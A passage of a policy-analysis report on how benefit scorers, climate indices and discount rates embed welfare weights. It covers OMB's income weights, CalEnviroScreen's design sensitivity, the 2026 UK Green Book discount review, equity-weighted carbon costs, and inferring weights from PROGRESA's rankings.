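The philosopher John Rawls made the idea of giving priority to the worst off famous in 1971. The best argument for it is that some losses, such as a benefit cut that leaves a family short of food, are so serious that no number of small gains to comfortable people should outweigh them. The strict version goes too far for most budgets, since it would prefer £1 for the worst-off person to £1 million for someone better off. Milder versions give extra weight to people who are badly off without ignoring everybody else. An authority could also use the idea as a limit, for example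 by forbidding any recommendation that takes a household below a set income.

A table of gains by group separates facts from values. The analyst estimates who gets what, and a minister who has to answer for the decision makes it. Governments commonly present tax changes this way. The table works well for a budget adviser, whose output a minister can read on one page, but it isn't enough on its own for a benefit scorer, which has to rank claims before any minister sees them.

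### Unweighted analysis also weights people

Defenders of income weights point out that cost-benefit analysis often values a thing by what people would pay for it, and richer people can pay more. Suppose a flood barrier would spare an L household and an H household the same amount of misery, and each would pay a third of 1% of its income for that, which is £50 for L and £150 for H. Adding up the pounds with "equal weights" counts H's relief three times as heavily as L's. Income weights at ε = 1 turn both figures into £100.

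At ε = 1.3, however, L's relief counts as £123 and H's as £89. The weights exactly cancel the effect of income only if willingness to pay rises with income at the rate ε, and it may not.

Many agencies also avoid the problem by using one average value for everyone. American regulators value each death they prevent at about $12 million, whatever the person's income. Viscusi calculates that applying the 2023 weights would have raised that to about $56 million for someone in a household on $25,000 and cut it to $320,000 for someone in a household on $1 million. In the final text, OMB told agencies not to weight these values, reasoning that a common value already contains a weight. Viscusi replies that this weight would match the 2023 weights only if willingness to pay for safety rose by 1.4% for each 1% rise in income. Most of the labour market studies he cites put the figure between about 0.5%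 and 0.7%.

Whoever is right about that figure, an authority using an advisory system should record whether it has valued each benefit in cash, by what the recipients would pay, or at a common average. Income weights make sense for the first two, but with the third they count the same concern twice. For instance, a climate index that gives a unit of clean air the same score for every resident has already departed from willingness to pay.

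### Whose idea of welfare?

Viscusi's most basic objection is that the formula assumes a particular ethical theory. It treats social welfare as the sum of everyone's utility and gives everybody the same utility function. But people differ, and nobody can measure whether a pound gives one person more utility than another on the same income. He also complains that no outsider could reproduce the figure of 1.4, because OMB pointed to six lines of evidence without showing how it had combined them.

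The formula also doesn't match what politicians say elsewhere. President Biden had promised not to raise taxes on households with incomes below $400,000, yet the weights published under his administration counted a dollar for a household at that level as less than 10 cents. Every past president of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis, the main professional body, signed a letter opposing the weights, although the letter supported reporting who gains and loses.

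Defenders answer that leaving out the weights is also a choice, since it sets ε to 0, and that it is a worse one. In its public comments, the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning American think tank, calls the neglect of diminishing marginal utility "a clear empirical flaw" in much current practice. An ε of 0 is well outside the range that Acland reports, and Viscusi himself has often estimated utility functions in which ε is 1.

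The evidence that ε is positive is much stronger than the evidence for choosing 1.3 over 1.5. The data cannot show that a government ought to add up utilities at all. That part of Viscusi's objection holds, but it applies equally to adding up pounds. If a rule should be judged by whether it reflects society's preferences, as he argues, somebody has to find out what those preferences are.

### Whether redistribution belongs in the tax system

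Another objection is that, even if poorer people should get more, weighting projects is a wasteful way to do it. Viscusi gives the example of a household with an income of $25,000 and a house worth the same amount. With the 2023 weights, the house counts as worth $116,400, so an agency could justify spending up to that much to protect it from flood or fire. If the agency instead gave the owner $70,700, the owner would be $45,700 better off than with the house, and taxpayers would save $45,700.

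This is a good objection where somebody will actually make the payment. A flood agency usually has no power to hand out cash, and if the legislature doesn't pay the household either, it gets neither the barrier nor the money. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how well the tax and benefit system already works, which differs a lot between countries.

This argument is much weaker for software that deals with benefits, because those payments are part of the system that is supposed to do the redistributing. Scott Farrow, one of nine experts whom OMB's regulatory office asked to review the draft circular, pointed out that a transfer nets to zero only if ε is 0. Moving £100 from an L household to an H household leaves an unweighted total unchanged, but at ε = 1.3 it lowers the weighted total by £187.

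That zero has appeared in real analyses. Equitable Growth (2023), a think tank that supports weights, describes a 2019 proposal to restrict eligibility for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main American food benefit. The official analysis counted billions of dollars in lost benefits only as a "transfer" from recipients to the government. Speck (2026) reports in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* that Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center respond to the same weakness differently. They argue that the White House should exempt tax and benefit rules from compulsory cost-benefit analysis because it gives little useful guidance on many of them. An authority that runs a benefit scorer can accept either position, but neither justifies treating an unweighted total as neutral.

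### Thin data and extreme weights

Weights are reliable only if the estimates of who gains and who pays are reliable. Landlords may pass the cost of a new duty on to their tenants through higher rents, for example, and Joseph Cordes, another of the nine reviewers, warned that such effects are hard to trace. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026) nevertheless supports revising the 2003 text, with caveats. Glenn Blomquist, also a reviewer, added that an agency that estimates the distribution of benefits but not of costs could report that it had helped a disadvantaged group when it had left that group worse off.

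Acland accepts that the simple method has errors and shows how to reduce them. Analysts often know only which band a household's income falls in, and the weight at the middle of a band is too low, because weights rise faster below the middle than they fall above it. For a band from £10,000 to £20,000, the midpoint weight is 2.46, but the average weight is 2.61 if households are spread evenly across the band. Using income before taxes and benefits causes a larger error in the other direction, because poor households have more to live on than their gross income. Records on individual households solve most of these problems, if the agency can find a sample that resembles the people affected.

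A benefits agency's software can typically draw on claimants' incomes and family details, which is far better data than an analyst assessing a dam ever had. A climate index may contain only neighbourhood averages, which can mislead. Viscusi imagines a street with one house worth $400,000 and another worth $50,000, where each owner's household income equals the value of the house and there is a 1% risk that a disaster destroys both. Under the 2023 weights, protection is worth $384 for the first house and $882 for the second, an average of $633 per house. If both houses were worth $50,000, the average would be $882. A poor household therefore drops down the ranking when a rich one moves in next door, although its own risk hasn't changed.

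At very low and very high incomes, the formula produces weights that few people would defend. In the American version, a dollar for a household with an income of $1 million counted as less than 3 cents. Acland and the late David Greenberg recommend limiting weights to between 0.2 and 5, though Acland says these limits are arbitrary. With a reference income of £30,000 and ε at 1.3, the limits would apply to incomes below about £8,700 and above about £103,500, so the weights for L and H would not change.

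The reviewers agreed more than the public argument suggests. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (Blomquist, 2025) quotes all nine. Eight wanted the conventional unweighted estimate to come first, and the ninth, Christina Romer, did not say. Three of the eight, including Blomquist, would accept weighted figures as a supplement. Romer wanted agencies to report costs and benefits for each group before applying any ε, and Viscusi wanted standard income categories so that readers could compare agencies.

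UCSF PRHE's *OMB's draft Circular A-4 falls short on equity* (2023), from a health research programme at the University of California, San Francisco, criticised the draft from the other side, objecting that it left analysis of who gains and loses optional. An authority could therefore make the table of gains and losses by group compulsory with support from both camps, and show the weighted total beneath it. It would still have to choose the weights for a system that must rank cases automatically.

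### What people choose when someone asks them

Surveys can show whether the public would accept giving up some total benefit for a fairer split. Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, using a real problem at GetCalFresh, an online service that helps Californians apply for SNAP. In San Diego County, about 23% of adults below the poverty line mainly speak Spanish, but Spanish speakers made up about 7% of the applicants the service reached through its default Google advertising. Spanish-language adverts cost more for each completed application, so software that maximised applications per dollar mostly bought English adverts.

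The researchers first measured the trade-off. If the service spent its whole daily budget on English adverts, it could expect 36 English-speaking and 3 Spanish-speaking applicants. Spending it all on Spanish adverts would bring in 7 English speakers and 13 Spanish speakers. The researchers then showed American Democrats and Republicans six ways of dividing the budget, two at a time, and asked which they preferred. Some respondents saw these figures. Others saw either a version in which Spanish speakers were cheaper to reach or one of three invented trade-offs. Of the 2,000 people recruited, 1,532 passed the attention and understanding checks.

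With the figures above, an estimated 27% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans preferred the split that produced the most applications. In the cheaper version, the shares were 26% and 46%. Most people in both parties would therefore give up some applications to reach more Spanish speakers.

The result reversed when the researchers asked respondents whether they would rather recruit one Spanish-speaking applicant or six English-speaking ones (three in another version). Majorities in both parties chose the larger number. This may be partly because the trade-off was steeper. Moving the whole budget to Spanish adverts gains 10 Spanish speakers and loses 29 English speakers, or about three for each one gained, while the first version of the new question doubled that loss to six. But Koenecke and colleagues point out that many people had picked a split in the middle of the budget range, whereas someone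 who gives each applicant a fixed value would always choose one end.

That finding is awkward for the whole method, because a welfare weight is such a fixed value. People who want a reasonable share for each group, rather than as many as possible of either, need a rule about shares. An authority can declare such a rule alongside its weights, but it should say which takes precedence. The Biden administration's Justice40 policy aimed to direct 40% of the benefits of certain federal programmes to disadvantaged communities, and Viscusi notes that the 2023 guidance never explained how the income weights would work with that target.

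GetCalFresh changed its advertising budget so that the share of Spanish speakers would roughly match the 23%. The survey is weaker evidence for setting a national budget. The researchers did not translate the survey into Spanish or aim it at people who receive SNAP. The respondents had nothing at stake, and some may have chosen the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

### Who should choose the number

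Ministers can set weights quickly and have to defend them in public, but the next government can drop them just as quickly, as happened in Washington. Weights that a legislature has approved should last longer and stand up better in court. Viscusi expected American judges to question weights that no statute mentions. A federal appeals court also set a precedent on giving reasons in 1985, when it overturned an energy rule that relied on OMB's discount rate, because OMB had not explained how it chose the rate.

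A citizens' panel, in which residents chosen by lot hear evidence and discuss it over several days, could address the weakness that the SNAP survey exposed. Its members could see both versions of the question, notice that their answers conflict and decide which answer they stand by. The panel should only advise, because nobody elected its members.

The software supplier should have no say in the weights, and the agency's analysts should not have the final say. Blomquist worries that asking analysts to put weights into their main estimate would push them to act as members of the political team. That pressure would probably be greater in a system whose settings few outsiders see.

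The legislature could require declared weights and fix a permitted range for ε, perhaps 1 to 1.5, and the responsible minister could choose a figure within that range and publish the reasons. A panel or survey could inform both decisions. A small municipality could adopt the national figure, since it has no better evidence about what a pound is worth to its residents.

The minister should choose ε before seeing any rankings. Otherwise, in the example of the two programmes, a minister who preferred the H programme could pick an ε of 1.1 and one who preferred the L programme could pick 1.2, and either could find an economist to defend the figure. The authority can prevent this by publishing ε, with a date, before the developer runs the first ranking. The authority should then run each ranking again at both ends of the permitted range, so that officials can see which recommendations depend on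 the minister's choice.

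## Weighing places, countries and future people in climate spending

A climate adviser needs weights for places, generations and countries as well as for income. A flood barrier protects everyone who lives behind it, rich or poor. Most of them may not be born yet, and nobody knows what they will earn. Cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide reduces damage all over the world, so most of the benefit goes to people who pay no tax to the government that spent the money.

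### How an index picks places

California's CalEnviroScreen index gives each tract a percentile rank on indicators such as diesel fumes, asthma and unemployment. It then averages the ranks within four groups: exposure to pollution, environmental effects such as waste sites, sensitive populations and socioeconomic factors. The first two groups make up a pollution score, in which environmental effects get half weight, and the other two make up a population score. The index multiplies the two scores, which each run from 0 to 10, and the 25% cut-off applies to the product.

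*Mitigating Allocative Tradeoffs and Harms in an Environmental Justice Data Tool* (Huynh, Chin and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2024) examines how much the result depends on such choices. The team's 2023 preprint, *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool*, compares a tract that scores 9.2 for pollution and 4.3 for population with one that scores 6.5 and 6.1. Multiplying the two scores gives 39.6 for the first tract, which just misses the cut-off, and 39.7 for the second, which qualifies. Averaging them would put the more polluted tract ahead, by 6.75 to 6.3.

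Multiplying pollution and vulnerability scores makes sense if pollution does more harm to people who are already vulnerable, and adding them makes sense if each burden does the same harm regardless of the other. *Encoding Justice with Data* (Daouda and Gould, 2026) reports that Michigan and Pennsylvania multiply, while Maryland and New York add. New York also gives climate risks double weight within its environmental score and designates 35% of its tracts.

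In California, the typical gap between the 60th and 80th percentiles of an indicator is 0.6 standard deviations, while the gap between the 80th and 99th is 2.6. Because the index uses percentile ranks, it treats these gaps as roughly equal, so extreme pollution adds little extra to a tract's score.

Indicators with equal weights in the formula can also differ in how much they affect which tracts are designated. Poverty, unemployment and low education tend to occur in the same tracts, so together they push the total score up. Huynh and colleagues tested how well each indicator alone separates designated tracts from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Education scored 0.91 and pesticide use 0.52. Heavy pesticide use therefore does much less to get a farming district designated than the published weights suggest.

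### How many places depend on the design

The researchers rebuilt version 4.0 of the index and reproduced every official designation. They then varied three choices: whether to use percentiles or standardised values, whether to multiply or average, and whether to include extra health data. Across all the combinations, 16.1% of tracts (about 1,290 of 8,035) changed status at least once, though only about 2,000 qualify at any time. Switching to standardised values alone changed the status of 5.3% of tracts. In a separate test, removing one of the four groups of indicators changed the status of between 7.4% and 16.9%.

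Tracts near the cut-off were the least stable. A tract at the 75th percentile could move by 44 percentile ranks between versions, compared with 18 for a tract at the 95th. The researchers call the changes small, which understates them a little, since replacing multiplication with averaging and adding several diseases amounts to a redesign. But a competent analyst could have defended any of these versions. The researchers think 16.1% is too low, because they didn't try every reasonable alternative.

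The earlier estimate of $2.08 billion in extra funding (uncertainty range $1.56 billion to $2.41 billion) comes from this study, which compared tracts just above the line with tracts just below it. Another 400 tracts would have qualified under the researchers' alternative version and missed out on an estimated $632 million.

No version of the index is neutral between groups. The alternative favoured tracts with more people of color in poverty but designated fewer people of color overall. Adding cancer or kidney disease to the health indicators would make some tracts with large Black populations lose their designation, because it dilutes the effect of low birthweight, which is especially common among Black infants. The index measures respiratory health by emergency visits for asthma, which misses immigrants who rarely use emergency rooms. Replacing that measure with survey data on chronic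 lung disease helped tracts where at least 30% of residents were born abroad.

Someone inside the agency could exploit this freedom through settings that could each pass for an ordinary technical choice. Huynh and colleagues used a computer to search for the settings that most helped or hurt one political party. The settings it found raised the number of designated tracts in that party's districts by up to 39% or cut it by up to 34%. The search did not test whether anyone had manipulated the index this way.

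One remedy is to accept a tract that qualifies under any of several versions. California did this in 2022, when it kept 307 tracts that had qualified only under the previous version. The researchers calculate that combining the two versions reduced the instability by 40.7%, and that adding their alternative as a third would bring the reduction to 71.0%. More tracts then share the same money, but in their example adding one version increased the number of tracts by only 10%. Tiered funding or a lottery weighted by score would avoid the sharp cutoff.

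California released CalEnviroScreen 5.0 in July 2026. It still multiplies two scores, now built from 23 indicators, according to Source Cooperative (2026), which hosts a copy of the data. *CalEnviroScreen 5.0*, by OEHHA, the state office that develops the index, lists diabetes and small sites that emit toxic air pollutants as the new indicators. The state then published a preliminary list of disadvantaged communities and took comments until 14 August, according to CSAC's *CalEPA Releases Preliminary 2026 Disadvantaged Communities Designation for Public Comment* (2026). The 16.1% figure is for version 4.0, so the state would need to repeat the test on version 5.0. It could also tell residents of each tract that loses its status whether the cause was new data about the neighbourhood, which they can check against what they know, or a change of method, which is a policy choice.

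The federal index, CEJST, was vulnerable to political change. According to the National Academies' *Constructing Valid Geospatial Tools for Environmental Justice* (2024), federal agencies used it to find communities that could benefit from Justice40. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order behind Justice40, and the tool's official website went offline within days. Researchers outside government had saved the data and code, and they put a copy back online. Auditors of software that still relies on CEJST should ask which copy it uses and who, if anyone, is responsible for updating it.

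### Future people and the Ramsey rule

Governments usually mark down future gains by a fixed percentage for each year of waiting. Many of them derive this discount rate, r, from a formula named after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + μg

Here δ is pure time preference, the yearly discount on a gain solely because it comes later. Consumption per person grows at rate g each year. The elasticity of marginal utility, μ, sets how much less a gain counts when it goes to a richer generation, as ε does for richer people today. If people become 1.5% richer each year and μ is 1.25, an extra pound loses about 1.9% of its value each year. Adding a δ of 0.5% makes r about 2.4%.

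The term μg is an income weight for people in the future. After 50 years of 1.5% growth, the average person consumes 2.1 times as much as today, so the income formula gives that person a weight of 0.39. Pure time preference, δ, then lowers it to 0.31. If growth stopped, only δ would remain, and if people became poorer, μg would turn negative and raise the value of helping them. A climate adviser that uses a fixed discount rate therefore assumes that growth will continue, even in futures where climate damage stops or reverses it.

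### The British review of 2026

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (February 2026) set δ at 0.5%, μ at 1 and g at 2%, and added 1% for catastrophic and similar risks, giving a discount rate of 3.5% for the first 30 years. The rate fell to 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% for years 76 to 125, because the distant future is more uncertain.

The Treasury had also commissioned an independent review, *Green Book Discount Rate Review*. In June, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended a rate of 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% up to year 75 and 2.25% up to year 125. They lowered g to 1.5%, since the old figure reflected growth between 1949 and 1999, and raised μ to 1.25. They then subtracted 0.5 percentage points for the possibility of rare economic disasters, which makes saving more valuable. This gave 1.875%. After comparing it with government bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidance, they settled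 on 2% and added 1 percentage point for the risk in an ordinary public project, which tends to pay off most when society is already doing well.

Some projects, such as pandemic preparedness programmes, are worth most in a disaster, when people are poorer and need the help more. For these "social insurance" projects, the review recommended a discount rate of 1.5% for the first 30 years, then 1% and later 0.75%, to be used only with the Treasury's consent.

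Each rate applies only to the years in its own band. To value £1 million received 50 years from now under the February schedule, an analyst divides it by 1.035 thirty times and by 1.03 twenty times.

| Schedule | Value today of £1m in 50 years |
|---|---|
| February 2026: 3.5%, then 3% | £197,000 |
| February 2026 without pure time preference: 3%, then 2.57% | £248,000 |
| Review, standard projects: 3%, then 2.5% | £251,000 |
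| Review, social insurance projects: 1.5%, then 1% | £524,000 |

The standard schedule raises the value by 27%, to almost the same level as the old schedule without δ, although the review kept δ at 0.5%. Lower expected growth and the other changes increased the weight given to people 50 years from now about as much as no longer discounting them for being born later would have.

The social insurance label would more than double the value again. The review gives pandemics and terrorism as examples, but adds that climate economists have long used the same reasoning to justify cutting emissions. A department with a flood scheme would have an obvious motive to apply for the lower rate. If software assigns the label, an auditor should check each case for evidence that the scheme's benefits come mainly when the whole economy is in trouble, not just when a river is high.

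The review also recommended lowering ε, the figure used to calculate the Green Book's income weights, from 1.3 to 1.25 to match μ. This would barely change the earlier comparison of the L and H households, with a pound for L counting 3.9 times as much as a pound for H instead of 4.2 times. But it would correct a mismatch in the February guidance, under which a government was more averse to inequality between two people alive today than between one of them and a grandchild. Freeman and Groom also found that departments use income weights inconsistently, and wanted them to become routine.

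The Treasury published its response with the October Budget. Ministers cut the headline rate to 3%, promised a review every five years, and accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. The Treasury updated its discounting guidance the same day (EconoTimes, *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response*, 2026). Since ministers didn't accept every recommendation, an agency should take its later rates and its ε from the updated guidance, not the review. If a supplier changed only the first rate and left 3% in place for years 31 to 75, the £1 million would be worth £228,000.

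Health benefits need a separate check because software could adjust for rising incomes twice. The February guidance discounted health benefits at only 1.5%, because an extra year of life doesn't lose value as people get richer. The review would instead raise the money value of health by about 2% a year and then apply the standard rate. Either method works, but using both would multiply the value of preventing a heat death 50 years from now by about 2.7.

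### Whether fairness belongs in the rate

In 2006 the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, argued that pure time preference was indefensible when a decision irreversibly moves a lot of wealth from future people to present ones. As a compromise, the Treasury required analysts of projects lasting more than 50 years to repeat the calculation with pure time preference set to zero and explain the difference.

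Freeman and Groom want to end this test. They think a present value should be a single number representing the Treasury's best view of welfare. For projects that span generations, departments would also publish the undiscounted gains and losses for each period, so that ministers could discuss fairness separately. Experts disagree about whether δ should be zero, and there is little good evidence on what the public thinks. A second rate also lets a department choose between two present values.

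The choice can change how projects rank. Suppose project P brings £400,000 in 10 years and project Q brings £1.3 million in 50 years, at the same cost.

| Method | P | Q | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 schedule | £284,000 | £256,000 | P |
| The same without pure time preference | £298,000 | £322,000 | Q |
| Review, standard schedule | £298,000 | £327,000 | Q |
| Undiscounted time profile | £400,000 in year 10 | £1.3m in year 50 | Ministers decide |

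The time profile is better for a minister considering one large project. It shows who gains and when, while a present value hides transfers between generations in the discount rate. It also avoids the problem that, over very long horizons, a tiny change in the discount rate has an enormous effect on the result. For projects that last more than 125 years, the review recommends a full welfare analysis without a standard discount rate.

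Software that ranks hundreds of projects is different, because a table beside the ranking can't change the order. Only the discount rate can, and the recommended rate still includes a δ of 0.5%, which alone cuts the weight of someone living 100 years from now to 0.61. Publishing the profile separately therefore doesn't remove the judgement about future people from the rate.

An authority could base its recommendations on one published schedule, as the review proposes, and still have the auditor rerun the ranking with δ set to zero. The department could not choose between the two rankings, but ministers would learn which projects' positions depend on how future people are treated. Ministers would also see the time profile of any project that lasts longer than a generation.

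### Whose damage counts

The social cost of carbon is the money value of the harm done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Analysts run a model of the climate and the economy, run it again with an extra tonne, and add up the discounted difference in damage. A climate adviser can use the result to compare, say, insulation with electric buses. The result depends heavily on which countries the analyst includes.

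A domestic count covers only damage within the country spending the money. In its first term, the Trump administration moved from a global count to a domestic one, and the American estimate for a tonne emitted in 2020 fell from about $50 to about $7 at the same 3% discount rate. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency published a global figure of $190, using a 2% rate and newer models. The second Trump administration withdrew the official estimates in 2025 and told agencies to stop putting a money value on these emissions unless the law requires it. Software that took its carbon value from federal guidance could have used several very different numbers within a decade.

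For advice on emissions, counting effects worldwide is easier to defend than counting only domestic ones. If every country ignores the damage it does abroad, every country cuts emissions too little, including those that would gain from a joint effort. Damage abroad also comes back through trade and migration. The argument for counting only domestic effects is that taxpayers fund the programme and ministers answer to them. The choice matters little for flood defences, because their benefits stay local.

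A global count still has to add up losses in rich and poor countries. Equity weighting multiplies each country's loss by an income weight before adding. Suppose a tonne does £30 of damage in rich countries, where the average income is £40,000, and £30 in poor countries, where it is £10,000. The country doing the analysis is rich and suffers £5 of the damage. With ε at 1.25, the possible totals are:

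| Method | Cost of one tonne |
|---|---|
| Domestic | £5 |
| Global, unweighted | £60 |
| Global, weighted, reference income £10,000 | £35 |
| Global, weighted, reference income £20,000 | £84 |
| Global, weighted, reference income £40,000 | £200 |

The reference income matters much more here than in a ranking of two programmes, where it cancels out. A government compares the carbon figure with the cost of cutting emissions, which its own taxpayers pay in ordinary pounds. The reference should therefore be the income of those taxpayers, which in this example gives £200. An agency could use average world income instead, get less than half that figure, and still truthfully report that it had applied equity weights.

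Germany's environment agency has included equity weights in its recommended values. In 2020 it put the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide at €195 with a pure time preference of 1%, and at €680 with a pure time preference of 0%. Both figures use equity weights, so the whole difference comes from the weight given to future people. The American figure of $190 has no equity weights. The models behind it value a death in proportion to the average income of the country where it happens, so deaths in richer countries count for more.

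Critics of equity weighting, like critics of domestic income weights, argue that a government this concerned about people in poor countries could send them money. Few governments send anything close to what the weights would justify. Some climate models avoid this conflict with Negishi weights, named after the economist Takashi Negishi, which give richer regions more weight so that the model's optimal policy never includes transferring income to poorer ones. This keeps the model close to how governments behave, but it also builds the present distribution of income into the results. *Coase Meets Negishi* (Lang, Gordon and Kotchen, 2026) connects welfare weights in climate economics with property rights.

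Britain avoids much of the argument by basing its carbon price on its emissions target instead of an estimate of damage. Setting the price this way doesn't require deciding which countries' damage to count, although the target itself reflects a view of what Britain owes the rest of the world. The February guidance warned that the standard discount rate may not fit projects abroad. With δ at 0.5% and μ at 1.25, the Ramsey rule gives a rate of 2.4% for a country growing at 1.5% a year and 5.5% for one growing at 4%. Using one rate for both would favour long-lived projects in the faster-growing country.

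### What to ask of a climate adviser

An auditor should ask the agency for its settings and then rerun the system with different ones.

| Setting | What the agency should state | What the auditor should try |
|---|---|---|
| Discount schedule | The rate for each period, the values of δ, μ and g, and any special rates | δ at zero, the previous official schedule, and no special rates |
| Countries counted | Domestic or global, any equity weights and their reference income | The other count, and weights on and off |
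| Index weights | Every indicator, its weight, how the parts combine and the cut-off | Averaging for multiplying, standardised values for percentiles, and each group of indicators left out |

Some of these tests won't apply to every system. CalEnviroScreen, for instance, has no discount rate, and which countries are counted matters only if the system puts a value on emissions.

For each test, the auditor should report how many places gain priority and how many lose it. The net change can be near zero even when many tracts switch, because an index with a fixed 25% cut-off always designates about the same number of tracts. The auditor should also report how much money would move, and the incomes and ethnic make-up of the places that gain and lose priority. Changing one setting at a time shows which choice matters most, but the auditor should also change several together, because a tract may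 keep its priority under each change alone and lose it when two are combined.

The auditor should fix the list of tests before seeing any results. Otherwise the auditor could choose versions of the index that make it look fragile, or the agency could choose ones that make it look solid. The agency should then publish how often each place kept its status. A place that qualifies in every version has a strong claim to the money. If a place qualifies in only half of them, an official should look at local evidence before applying the cut-off.

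## Working out the weights behind a ranking

An auditor can rerun a climate index with other settings to see which places owe their priority to a technical choice. To check whether a system follows its declared weights, the auditor has to work backwards from the ranking to the weights that would produce it. Economists have done this for decades. McFadden (1976), in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, used the decisions of California's highways division to infer the rule behind its choice of freeway routes.

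### A check by hand

The simplest version needs only two rankings and some arithmetic. Suppose the authority has declared the Green Book weights, so a pound for an L household counts 4.17 times as much as a pound for an H household. An auditor finds that, at equal cost, the system:

- ranks £90 for each L household above £100 for each H household
- ranks £120 for each H household above £100 for each L household.

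Let w be L's weight divided by H's. The first ranking makes sense only if 90w is more than 100, so w is above 1.11. The second makes sense only if 100w is less than 120, so w is below 1.20. The system therefore gives L households slightly more weight than H households, but far less than the declared ratio of 4.17 would give them. Because H's income is three times L's, w equals 3^ε, so ε is between 0.10 and 0.17 instead of 1.3.

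Most pairs of recommendations reveal much less. If the system ranks £100 for L above £50 for H, the auditor learns only that w is above 0.5. Close calls narrow the range. An auditor who can run the software can create close calls by varying the gains, but one who has only past recommendations has to search the records for them.

This check also assumes that everybody knows what each household gains. That is nearly true of a cash payment, but not of a training course or a home visit from a nurse.

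### Favoured, or likely to gain more?

A system may offer a training course to L households first because it favours them or because they gain more from the course. If the course adds £100 to either household's income, L's weight must be at least as high as H's. If it adds £200 for L and £100 for H, equal weights would produce the same order. If it adds £500 for L and still £100 for H, the order would be the same even if a pound for L counted only a quarter as much as a pound for H.

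Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, developed a method for telling these cases apart. They write the value of serving household i as

Vᵢ = w(xᵢ) × (b₁Δv₁ᵢ + b₂Δv₂ᵢ + … + a)

Each Δv is the household's gain on one outcome, such as consumption or child health, and each b is the value of one unit of that outcome. The constant a is the value of serving a household regardless of how much it gains. The welfare weight, w, depends on the household's characteristics, x, such as its income and size.

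The first step is to estimate how much households gain from the programme. The best source is a trial that assigns the programme at random, because the analyst can then compare similar households with and without it. The difference in their outcomes is the treatment effect, which may vary by type of household. The analyst uses this variation to predict the gain for every household in the ranking.

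In the second step, a computer searches for the values of w, b and a that make the observed ranking most likely. It treats the ranking as a series of contests. The top household beats everyone else, then drops out, and the next household beats everyone who is left. The probability that household i wins its contest is

Pᵢ = exp(Vᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(Vₖ)

where the sum covers household i and every household below it. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the likelihood of the whole ranking. Statisticians call this a ranked or "exploded" logit. It allows for some error, so a household with a slightly lower V can still come out ahead.

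The two rankings in the hand-worked example fit the order H £120, L £100, L £90, H £100. With gains measured in tens of pounds, which sets how much error the model expects, the likelihoods are:

| L's weight relative to H's | Likelihood of this order |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.086 |
| 1.15 | 0.197 |
| 4.17 | Less than one in a trillion |

Chance would produce this order one time in 24, a probability of 0.042. Of the three weights, 1.15 fits best, as expected from the bounds.

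The second step can go wrong if the weights are allowed to depend on everything that affects the gains. The computer could then set every b to zero, ignoring gains, and explain the whole ranking through the weights. To prevent this, the analyst must name some characteristics that affect how much a household gains but not how much weight it gets, an assumption called an exclusion restriction. For example, a household might gain more because of the number of women aged 20 to 34 living in it, which is an unlikely reason for a government to favour it. If households that gain more for this reason consistently rank above others with the same income, size and education, the ranking is responding to gains.

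An analyst who can't defend any such exclusion can fix some of the values and estimate the rest. The hand-worked check does this by assuming that only pounds gained matter.

### The weights behind PROGRESA

Björkegren and colleagues applied the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, then about $20. Families had to send their children to school or take them for regular medical visits. Within poor villages, the government ranked households by a poverty score based on traits such as family structure, indigenous language, occupation and housing. Researchers could study the programme as a randomised trial because the government chose 320 of 506 villages by chance to start in 1998 and made the other 186 wait until 2000.

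The team used November 1999 survey data on 6,784 eligible households to estimate the programme's benefits. On average, the programme raised consumption by about 16% and reduced sickness by 0.165 days per young child, but it barely changed school attendance. Consumption rose more in Indigenous households than in others. The team then looked for the weights behind the ranking of 7,767 households with both a child aged 5 or under and one aged 6 to 16. These households received nearly identical payments, so each cost about the same to serve.

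The table gives the results as logarithms. A positive figure means more priority or weight, and a negative figure means less.

| Characteristic | Priority in the 1999 ranking | Weight behind the 1999 ranking | Weight behind the 2003 ranking | Weight in the 2023 residents' survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.606 | −0.174 | 0.062 | 0.065 |
| Income (log) | −0.237 | −0.190 | −0.072 | −0.071 |
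| Each extra person | 0.116 | 0.104 | 0.086 | 0.015 |
| Each year of the head's age | −0.020 | −0.016 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 | −0.416 | −0.065 |

Indigenous households ranked well above similar non-indigenous households because they gained more, even though the ranking gave them less weight. After the researchers accounted for gains, the estimate was −0.174, which means that an indigenous household had about 0.84 times the weight of a similar non-indigenous one (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 0.96). Indigenous households' lead was therefore smaller than their gains would justify. With equal weights for everyone, their priority figure would have been 1.987 instead of 0.606.

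The model measures consumption in logs, so an extra peso already counts for less in a household that consumes more, just as it would with ε at 1. The income figure of −0.19 adds to that effect. If consumption rises in proportion to income, the effective ε for gains in consumption is about 1.19. An auditor checking a declared ε of 1.3 in this kind of model should look for an income figure near −0.3, not −1.3.

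The researchers also tested for paternalism, meaning that the government values what families do with the money differently from how the families value it. A government that trusted parents' choices would value giving them the cash but put no separate value on how they used it, so every b would be zero. The researchers strongly rejected this hypothesis (p = 4 × 10⁻¹³). The ranking implied a higher value on consumption than households placed on it. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026) suggests this may be because the programme's designers worried that parents weren't spending enough on their children.

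By the model's estimates, 55% of the programme's value came from simply providing the transfer, about 45% from higher consumption, and less than 1% from health and schooling, although policy documents listed children's health and education as main aims. The low share partly reflects how little attendance changed, and the estimates for both outcomes are imprecise, but an auditor should still ask the agency about a gap like this.

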